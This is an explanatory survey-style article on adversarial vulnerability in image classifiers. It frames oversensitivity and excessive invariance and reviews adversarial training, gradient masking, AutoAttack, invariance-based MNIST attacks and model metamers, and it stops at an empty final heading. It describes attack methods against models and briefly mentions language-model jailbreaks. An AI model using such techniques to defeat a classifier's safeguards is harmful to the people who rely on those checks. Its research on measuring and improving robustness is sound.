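# Adversarial vulnerability as a failure to share human invariances

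## Two ways a model can disagree with people about what matters

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "cat" or "container ship". Modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts their internal parameters until their labels match the ones people gave to a large set of example pictures. Researchers rely on a few standard sets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The best networks match or exceed human accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but they can fail badly on pictures that somebody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while people's judgment of it stays the same.

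Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a photograph that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose it. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging about 0.65 percent of the brightness range.

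Random noise harms a network's accuracy far less than targeted changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Targeted changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

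### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a system's response the same. People have many invariances. For example, we still recognize a cat in dim light or when it is half hidden behind a sofa. A classifier must have them too, because it maps an enormous number of possible images onto a short list of labels. Problems arise when its invariances differ from ours.

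Write H(x) for the label people give to an image x, and f(x) for the model's label. Start from an image on which the two agree, and let x′ be an altered version of it. There are two ways to go wrong:

- Oversensitivity: H(x) = H(x′) but f(x) ≠ f(x′). The model's answer changes although people see no relevant change.
- Excessive invariance: H(x) ≠ H(x′) but f(x) = f(x′). The model's answer stays the same although people see a relevant change.

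Suppose, to invent a case, that x is a photograph of a cat on a lawn, and someone makes four altered copies.

| | Model still answers "cat" | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **People still see a cat** | Copy 1, slightly darkened. Model and people both ignore the change. | Copy 2, with a faint speckle nobody notices. The model answers "toaster": oversensitivity. |
| **People now see a rabbit** | Copy 3, with the cat retouched into a rabbit. The model still answers "cat": excessive invariance. | Copy 4, with a rabbit pasted over the cat. The model answers "rabbit", as people do. |

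The definitions compare pairs of images, so a model that answered "truck" to copy 4 would be wrong but still sit in the same cell of the table. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, also point out that one mistake can count as either error, depending on the starting image. Copy 3 shows excessive invariance when compared with the original cat. It shows oversensitivity when the starting image is another rabbit photograph that the model labels correctly, since people say "rabbit" to both images and the model does not.

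In practice, a limit on how far x′ may lie from x keeps the two errors distinct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, build this limit into both definitions. Without it, excessive invariance would be trivial to find, because any unrelated digit that the model misreads as an 8 would count as an altered version of an 8. In their example of an error within the limit, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but an excessively invariant model still answers 3.

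H(x) also needs care, because people disagree and some images have no sensible label. Tramèr and colleagues counted a human label as changed only when more than 70 percent of their labellers agreed on the new one, and they set aside a "garbage class" for images that people cannot label at all. Whether that class should count is still an open question. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) moved CIFAR-10 images further and further from the originals while holding the model's label fixed. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the model's confidence in the original label stayed close to 100 percent. The human evidence is limited to a pilot with five people, though a second network that Borji used as a stand-in for a human viewer fell to 48.5 percent accuracy.

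The stricter definition excludes these images because people give them no label. The broader one includes them and seems closer to what anybody would want, because a model should notice that the cat is gone. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, reasonably argue that training teaches a classifier to tell cats from rabbits, not cats from noise, so its answers to noise are little evidence of how it separates cats from rabbits.

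### Same in what sense?

"People see no relevant change" can mean at least three things. People may be unable to tell two images apart. The images may look different but belong to the same category, as two quite different photographs of cats do. Or they may be the same for the purpose at hand.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues drew distinctions of this kind in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) by asking what real attackers need. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automated copyright filter. They can crop the video, add a frame or re-film it off a television screen, and paying viewers will put up with this as long as they can follow the fight. The altered video therefore doesn't have to be indistinguishable from the original. For malware, human perception may not matter at all, only whether the program still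 does its damage.

Images that people can't tell apart belong to the same category, but people can easily distinguish most images within a category. Which differences matter also depends on the person's purpose. Two photographs of different cats are equivalent for someone sorting pets from vehicles, but not for someone looking for a lost cat.

Standard robustness benchmarks allow only small pixel changes, on the assumption that the changed image is indistinguishable from the original to people, and then score the category. Work on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in real data but that a small change can reverse, uses the same standard. Researchers use category alone when they ask people to name model metamers (synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations inside a model as a natural input), pictures with noise at particular levels of detail, or pictures that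 a model assigns to a class with high confidence. Human attention maps, which record the parts of a picture that people use to recognise the object, also rely on category alone. A perceptual metric, a computed distance meant to match how different two images look, is a graded version of indistinguishability. Similarity judgments are graded too, but the person decides which respects count, so they fall somewhere between category and purpose. With brain recordings, researchers infer sameness from the neural response instead of a stated judgment. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly, depend on purpose, because two prompts with hardly a word in common are the same if they make the same request.

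### Budgets, attacks and scores

To measure any of this, researchers have to specify which changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. This set of changes is called the threat model, though Gilmer and colleagues use the term more broadly to include the attacker's goals and knowledge of the system. For images, the set usually contains every picture within some distance ε of the original, where ε is called the perturbation budget.

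The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single number. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower it by up to eight. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Even if only whole-number changes are allowed, the number of permitted images has almost 3,800 digits. The usual ImageNet budget is half as large, 4/255.

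An attack budget of 8/255 mostly leaves people's judgment of an image unchanged, but not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study on the attacked images that fooled their best network. They estimated that people would score only about 90 percent on the full attacked test set. On the rest, the attack had changed what the picture showed, so the original label no longer fit. A model with a perfect score on this test would therefore be wrong on those images, because it would give labels that people no longer accept.

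The main defence is adversarial training: training on the worst altered inputs that can be found within a perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, S for the permitted changes, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y. E is the average over the training data. The inner part represents the attack, which is the change δ in S that raises the loss most. The outer part represents the defense, which adjusts θ to lower that loss. No one can solve the inner part exactly, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent is used to approximate it. It computes the gradient, which shows which way to change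 each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, moves δ back into S if it has left, and repeats. Ten steps of size 2/255 is a common choice.

Mądry and colleagues meant S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity. They used a pixel budget as a stand-in for human judgment and left better notions of similarity to future research.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. A stronger attack may always turn up, so a reported figure is an upper bound on the true one. Early figures were often far too high, and a common reason was gradient masking, where a defence removes the attacker's useful gradient without removing the inputs that fool the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that multiplying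 all of a network's output scores by a large constant can have this effect. Every label stays the same and the network is just as fragile, but it looks robust because the probability of the top class rounds to one, the computed gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of those completely and one in part. Where a defence cleaned up the image with a step that has no gradient, they calculated the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. They also listed signs that a defence hides gradients, including when an attack without access to the model's internals beats one with access, or when an attack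 that may change the image without limit still sometimes fails. Adversarial training showed none of these signs and withstood their attacks.

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model, so gradient masking does not stop it. They ran the suite on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

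AutoAttack is now the standard test, and scores on it have risen slowly. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 percent on CIFAR-10 against their own strongest attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 186 models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there scored 93.6 percent on clean images and 75.28 percent under attack at 8/255. An ordinary network can match that clean score with zero robust accuracy.

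### Robustness as alignment

All of this suggests that robustness is a form of representational alignment, the degree to which a model's internal representations are organised like those of people. Researchers usually measure this alignment by showing the same items to a model and to people and comparing their patterns of response, for example which pairs each treats as similar. If a network placed images close together when people do and far apart when people do, and based its labels on those positions, there would be little room for oversensitivity or excessive invariance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) defend a strong version of this view in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception", and argue that removing them requires bringing machine and human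 concepts much closer together.

By definition, a model that agreed with people on every possible image would have no adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance measure that always ranks images with the same human label as closer than images with different labels is as hard as building a classifier that agrees with people perfectly. No existing model comes close to perfect agreement, so the useful question is whether improving either agreement with people or adversarial robustness in imperfect models also improves the other.

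This hypothesis could turn out to be false. Models that resemble people on brain and behavioural measures might be as easy to fool as other models. Robust models might still sort images in ways people would not. Or training on human data might help, but no more than training on scrambled data of the same form, in which case the human content would not be what helped. There is already some evidence for the first two possibilities.

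*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model matches primate brain activity or human behaviour. The average brain-activity score explained at most 13 percent of the variation in robust accuracy. The average behaviour score explained about 7 percent, and only at the smallest of three perturbation limits, a quarter of one brightness step. Some individual benchmarks, notably those on texture and shape, explained much more, so the averages may hide a real link. Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven models built to imitate the brain's first stage of visual processing, because altered or masked gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them. Gradient masking may explain earlier reports that these models were robust.

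*Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), cautions more generally that models with more human-like representations do not always behave more like people.

Reznik and colleagues tested the other direction. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently put in different classes. Then 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority view of other people matched them at least 85 percent of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50 percent, because the two classifiers always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given choice. The result does show that none of the four matched people noticeably better than the others. Stronger evidence of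 a gap between models and people comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while individual people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

Defenders of the thesis can reply, mostly using points Reznik and colleagues make, that adversarial training constrains a model only within a tiny distance of natural images, and these pictures lay outside it. So the result counts against the claim that a good benchmark score makes a model categorise as people do, but it leaves open whether a broader kind of robustness would. This reply seems right, but it cannot be used every time. If defenders dismiss every robust model that disagrees with people as not "really" robust, they make the thesis true by definition. Testing it requires fixing the threat model and the measure of human likeness before looking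 at the results.

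## How robustness training makes models ignore changes people see

Adversarial training pushes a model to give every image within the perturbation budget the same label as the original. This does no harm if people would also give all those images the same label. But if a change within the budget can turn a 3 into a 5, a model that labels both images the same must get one wrong.

### Why no single budget works

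In a hypothetical example, each image consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, the brightness of an object and the brightness of the background. People ignore the background and call an image "dark" when the object is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise. The starting image is (0.4, 0.2), which people call dark, and the budget limits how much either number can change.

With a budget of 0.05, every permitted image is still dark, so a constant answer is correct. But training with this budget doesn't constrain the model's answer for (0.4, 0.9), where only the background has changed. The model may classify that image as light, which is oversensitivity. A budget of 0.7 covers that image, but it also covers (0.6, 0.2), which people call light. A model that gives the same answer across the whole budget classifies (0.6, 0.2) as dark, which is excessive invariance. Any budget large enough to prevent the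 error about the background causes an error about the object.

Tramèr and colleagues make the same argument for real images. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an image x that gives it a different human label. Pixel distances match human judgment poorly, so some images that people label the same as x are further from it than ε*(x). If the training budget is below ε*(x), the model may still misclassify those images, while a larger budget includes an image that should have a different label. Visual distances learned from data could reduce this mismatch but probably not remove it.

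Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a model that labels every input "cat" has no oversensitivity at all. Their workshop paper also gives a less trivial example, in which a classifier must tell whether a point lies on the inner or outer of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still scores nearly 100 percent on ordinary test points. But an attacker can move any inner point to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still label it "inner". Testing those same inner points for oversensitivity alone would reveal no problem.

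### Excessive invariance in ordinary networks

Models can also ignore changes people see without robustness training. Ordinary networks discard information at each layer, which makes it hard to work backwards from a classifier's scores to other images that would produce them. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network that discards nothing. Their "fully invertible RevNet" converts an image into an equally long list of numbers and can convert the list back into the original image exactly. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 of the numbers are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest.

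Because the network has an exact inverse, one can combine the scores from image A with all the unused numbers from image B and run the network backwards. The resulting picture looks like B, but the network gives it exactly the scores of A for all 1,000 classes. This worked on almost any pair of images. The network classified about as well as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5 percent against 30.4 percent. ResNet-152, a larger standard network, has no exact inverse, but a gradient search over the pixels found pictures with nearly the same property.

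Jacobsen and colleagues explain this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let y be the label, z_s the scores and z_n the unused numbers. Because the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, rewards only the first term on the right. Once the scores predict the training labels, basing them on more evidence about the class does not improve the loss. On MNIST, a separate classifier trained only on the unused numbers had an error rate of 0.34 percent, slightly lower than the scores' 0.39 percent. An attacker can therefore change what people see by altering the unused evidence, without changing the scores.

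Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds an opponent that tries to read the label from the unused numbers:

min over θ, max over φ of E[ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ]

The opponent q adjusts its parameters φ to predict the label as well as it can. The main network adjusts θ to classify correctly from the scores and to make the opponent fail. In practice, a further term pushes the scores and the unused numbers towards independence.

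On MNIST, the error of a classifier given the unused numbers rose from 0.34 to 27.70 percent, while the network's own error barely changed. Swapping the unused numbers now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. But the unused numbers still held a lot of information about the class, since random guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90 percent of the time. The accompanying proof that the scores hold up when an attacker shifts the data assumes that the unused numbers hold no information about the class.

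In a harder test, each training image contained an added pixel whose position indicated the digit's class, and the test images had no such pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57 percent of the test digits when trained with the usual loss, and still misclassified 35 percent with the new one.

These experiments don't limit how much a picture may differ from the original, and in that setting robustness training may even help. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for robust models, it is harder to find two images that people label differently but the model scores almost identically. Their own claim is about the model's final label when changes stay within a limit.

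### Rewriting digits within the budget

To test that claim, the workshop paper and Tramèr et al. both used MNIST, the only dataset on which models withstand large budgets. The usual budgets let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. At 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and paint a new stroke at 0.4. People notice both changes, but a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white ignores them, because 0.6 rounds to 1 and 0.4 rounds to 0. Rounding is therefore a very effective defence against small pixel changes, but it can also make a 1 and a 4 identical to the classifier.

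The automated attack starts from a test digit. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training digits from other classes, then picks the one closest to the test digit as a target. One version limits how much each pixel can change and blends the original towards the target as far as that limit allows. Another limits the number of changed pixels instead. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters, tries combinations of clusters, and uses an image generator to pick the most convincing result. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor.

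Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them untouched. They agreed almost perfectly on the untouched digits. They switched to a new label on 21 percent of the automated examples at 0.3, 37 percent of those at 0.4, and 88 percent of the handmade examples at 0.4. For the attack that limits the number of changed pixels, Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 percent of images got a new label, with at least 70 percent of labellers agreeing on the new digit. That figure is probably too high for this threshold, because they also count 34 images that kept the old label and 18 without agreement, which would total 107 images out of 100. The text of the workshop paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100.

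Next, they ran several models on the automated examples that people had relabelled and counted how often each model gave the new human label:

| Model | Few pixels changed (55 images) | Budget 0.3 (21 images) | Budget 0.4 (37 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust model that rounds pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

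These are small samples, and the results depend heavily on which undefended network is used. The one in the workshop paper agreed with people on only 54 percent of the few-pixel examples and none of the examples at 0.3, about the same as the adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks with the same design, trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training budget grew, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

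The most striking case is a certified model, which comes with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters its label. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the model kept the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade examples it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The proof is correct, but wherever people change their label within the certified range, it guarantees that the model keeps its old label and is therefore wrong.

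### Why ordinary test scores miss the error

A model this insensitive can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST doesn't contain digits like the altered ones. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black-and-white, so crude cues work. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5. This count is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and still works when pixel values change by 0.4, although no person would define an 8 that way.

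Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They measured the minimum distance between differently labelled training images, which was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, and compared it with the usual perturbation budgets. They also proved that some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust whenever the budget is at most half the distance between classes. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict.

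Both results can be true because the theorem covers only images in the data. A budget of 0.3 is less than half of 0.737, yet people relabelled some digits at that budget. An attacker only needs to produce an image that people read as a 5, and it doesn't have to match a real 5 from the dataset.

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help, and it does to some extent. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the trade-off on their own MNIST network, where adversarial training cut accuracy on the handmade examples from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. Compared with adversarial training alone, training on ordinary adversarial examples together with 500 altered digits that ten people had relabelled raised accuracy on the handmade examples to 71.0 percent, but lowered robust accuracy from 88.9 to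 79.0 percent. Training on the two kinds one after the other worked less well. The human labels were essential, because when the undefended network was trained on the altered digits with their automatically assigned labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9 percent.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) studies the same trade-off in language models and likewise proposes training against both kinds of error. It calls them "fickle" and "obstinate" errors.

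### From digits to photographs

A budget of 0.4 is more than ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), so the MNIST results do not automatically carry over to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the conflict is hidden in photographs only because nobody can yet train models that withstand large changes to them. Their examples mostly use budgets larger than 8/255. At 16/255, a cat can be made to look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

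Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, encountered this conflict when they trained CIFAR-10 models on perturbations of up to 16/255. Some attacks made a frog look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still required the model to answer "frog". Accuracy on clean images was 64.9 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for training at 8/255. Larger perturbations are harder to defend against anyway, so the drop alone doesn't prove that conflicting labels caused it. Their method lets the model's answer shift partway when the change is large, and it did better at both limits.

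A human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that people can sometimes see changes of 8/255, which Addepalli and colleagues treated as imperceptible. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and they judged that 727 of these no longer fitted the original label. The count is rough because the only judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4. On 39 percent of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same new answer.

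A network is excessively invariant when it keeps an image's original label after a change that leads people to drop that label. The network's answer differed from the original label on all 2,629 images, so none of them shows excessive invariance. Any such cases would be among the other 7,371 images, where Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would still give the original label.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) compared standard ImageNet models with robust ones trained at 4/255. Its algorithm starts from one photograph, say of a goose, and moves it towards another, say of a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the model's confidence, then makes a small correction to keep the confidence high. The final picture looks like the terrier, but the model still classifies it as a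 goose with high confidence. This worked on both standard and robust models.

They then blended each starting photograph with pairs of these end pictures and measured the model's average confidence in the original class. For ResNet-50, confidence was 0.56 after standard training and 0.83 after adversarial training, which fits the idea that robustness training increases invariance. For DeiT-S, which has a different design, adversarial training lowered confidence from 0.68 to 0.59. The end pictures for both robust models were also further from their targets than those for the standard models, which suggests less invariance. All these pictures lie far outside the 4/255 budget, and it is not obvious how a person would label a blend of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat.

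## Finding out which inputs a model treats as the same

With the altered digits in the previous section, researchers tested changes they had chosen beforehand, such as turning a 3 into a 5. In a more general test, they find an input that produces nearly the same activity inside the model as a natural image does, then ask people what they see in it. Jacobsen and colleagues could calculate such inputs exactly, but only because their network was invertible. For ordinary networks, researchers have to search for them.

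### Metamers

The idea comes from the study of colour vision. A full physical description of a light gives its intensity at every wavelength, but the human eye reduces this to three numbers, the responses of three kinds of cone cell. Two physically different lights look identical if they produce the same three responses, because no later stage of the visual system can recover the difference. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single one. Experiments with metamers later led to the theory that the eye has three kinds of colour sensor, which physiologists took more than a century to find.

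A single unit can show the same effect. Suppose it multiplies three input numbers by the weights (1, 1, 0) and adds the results. The input (2, 1, 5) gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and (1, 2, −40) gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The two inputs are metamers for this unit, and so is any other input whose first two numbers add up to 3, whatever the third number is. A person whose judgment depends on the sum of all three numbers would get 8 for the first input and −37 for the second, and so could tell them apart.

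Nobody can work out a deep network's metamers from its weights like this, but a gradient search can find some of them. Suppose the search starts from (0, 0, 7) and adjusts the input until the output matches the 3 produced by (2, 1, 5). The first two numbers rise equally because they have equal weights, while the third stays at 7 because its weight is zero. The search ends at (1.5, 1.5, 7), which is a true metamer of (2, 1, 5), although its third number is still the arbitrary starting value.

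### Asking people to name a model's metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran this kind of search on networks for vision and hearing. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Feed a natural image or sound into the network and record the activations A at a chosen stage.
2. Replace the input with random noise and compute its activations A′ at the same stage.
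3. Change the pixels or the sound wave, step by step, to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, the size of the mismatch relative to the size of A. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. Each search took 24,000 steps.
4. Check the match. The two sets of activations must be far more alike than those of randomly chosen pairs of natural inputs, on three different measures, and the network must give both inputs the same label.
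5. Ask people to classify the result.

In these networks, each stage depends only on the one before, so two inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage. They can still differ at earlier stages.

Feather and colleagues asked people only to name each metamer's category. They didn't require the metamer to look identical to the original, because a network trained only to recognise objects need not keep every detail that people can see.

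The vision experiment used 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, then 16 icons to choose from. In the hearing experiment, participants listened to two seconds of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 allowed words. Guessing would be right one time in 16 for images and almost never for words.

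People could recognise metamers from the early stages of most networks, largely because these resembled the originals. Recognition fell with depth in all ten standard visual networks and both standard hearing networks. At the latest stages of the visual networks it was close to chance, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as natural images. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise. Poor matching does not seem to explain this decline, because metamers with closer matches were no easier to recognise.

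Training without labels did not solve the problem. Four self-supervised networks, which learn by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture, did about as badly at their final stages. Training on restyled pictures, which makes a network rely less on texture, did not solve the problem either.

### Changes that help, and their relation to robustness

Adversarial training made the visual networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random changes of the same size did not. Adversarial training usually helped with the hearing networks too, especially when the attack altered the output of a simulated inner ear instead of the sound wave. Metamers made from the networks' late stages were still harder to recognise than natural inputs. The image scores also somewhat overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because with only 16 answers to choose from,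 people can beat chance even on badly distorted pictures.

This can be consistent with the MNIST results, where adversarial training made models ignore changes that people see. Those changes stayed within a size limit, whereas a metamer can be any distance from the original. Adversarial training could plausibly remove many of the invariances far from natural images while adding some close to them.

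Changing the architecture also helped. Many networks shrink an image between stages by keeping only some of its values. If they don't blur the image first, fine detail can turn into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing. LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet that reduces aliasing, had much more recognisable metamers at its intermediate stages, though those from its final stages improved little.

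Feather and colleagues then asked whether more robust networks had more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

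They also compared LowpassAlexNet with VOneAlexNet, which starts with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often. VOneAlexNet may be less robust than measured, though, since Hoak and colleagues had to drop this type of model because of altered or masked gradients.

There is also a logical reason to expect the two measures to diverge. An adversarial example reveals oversensitivity, while an unrecognisable metamer reveals excessive invariance, and a network can lose either fault without losing the other.

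### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. In general, metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task.

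If so, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching between networks every few steps of the search. Sets of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, gave recognisable late-stage metamers, but sets of standard transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with each other, did not. The study assessed recognisability with other networks and image-quality measures, so the result still needs a test with people.

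The same pattern appears in models that predict human brain responses to pictures. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) built images that preserve the predictions of one family of networks, and found that the images preserve other families' predictions much less well (*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*).

People might also have individual invariances of this kind, but nobody can check directly because the search needs full access to the system's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing remove many of these peculiar invariances from networks, so a recognition system can work without them.

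### Why passing is not enough

If a network reproduced human object recognition, people would put all of its metamers in the same category as the original. Even one well-matched metamer that people cannot recognise therefore shows that the network has an invariance people lack.

Passing the test shows much less, because the test can find invariances that people lack but cannot show that a model has the ones people do have. Feather and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its input. In the worked example, its only metamer for (2, 1, 5) would be (2, 1, 5) itself, which people would always recognise. But the model ignores nothing, so it has none of the invariances that let people recognise a cat in dim light. A model may also pass because the search missed the metamers that people would not recognise.

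### How the search affects the verdict

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the late stages of networks share human invariances. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that the main reason is that they searched in different ways. The searches all minimise a quantity of this form:

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

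Here x_t is the natural image, x is the image under construction, and g gives the network's activations at the chosen stage. The first term is the mismatch that Feather and colleagues minimised. R adds a preference about how the image should look, and λ sets its weight.

Some researchers leave R out, while others use it to suppress fine-grained noise, which makes the images look more natural. Nanda and colleagues added an adversarial version that favours images as different as possible from the original. They measured the difference with LPIPS, a perceptual metric that compares the activations two images produce in a trained network. In the worked example, R affects the choice among inputs whose first two numbers add up to 3. One version of R might keep the third number near 5, while the adversarial version would push it as far from 5 as possible.

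They then counted how often the finished image was closer to the original than to the noise the search had started from, again according to LPIPS:

| Network | No preference | Natural-looking | Different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, standard | 0% | 16% | 0% |
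| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51% | 46% | 14% |

The hostile search brought 12 of the 14 tested networks down to between 0 and 3 percent. The exceptions were the adversarially trained ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, at 14 percent, and VGG16, at 11 percent.

These near-zero scores may understate how similar the hostile images look to people, because LPIPS was used both to build the images and to score them. People judged only the images made with no preference. They ranked the networks in much the same order as LPIPS did, but gave the adversarially trained ones higher scores. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people matched the new image to the original 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for LPIPS.

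Nanda and colleagues recommend searching with no preference when comparing networks, since the hostile search makes nearly all of them look equally bad. This is sensible for ranking, but whether a network shares human invariances depends on all of its metamers, including those an ordinary search is unlikely to find. The hostile search is therefore more relevant to that question. Similarly, classifiers looked fairly reliable under random noise until Szegedy and colleagues searched for the worst changes.

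The search with no preference gives more evidence that similarly robust models can differ in how much they share human invariances. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained versions of VGG16 and ResNet-18 had similar robust accuracy, 48 and 51 percent, but 0.25 percent of VGG16's images were closer to the original than to the noise, compared with 63 percent of ResNet-18's.

### Searching without gradients

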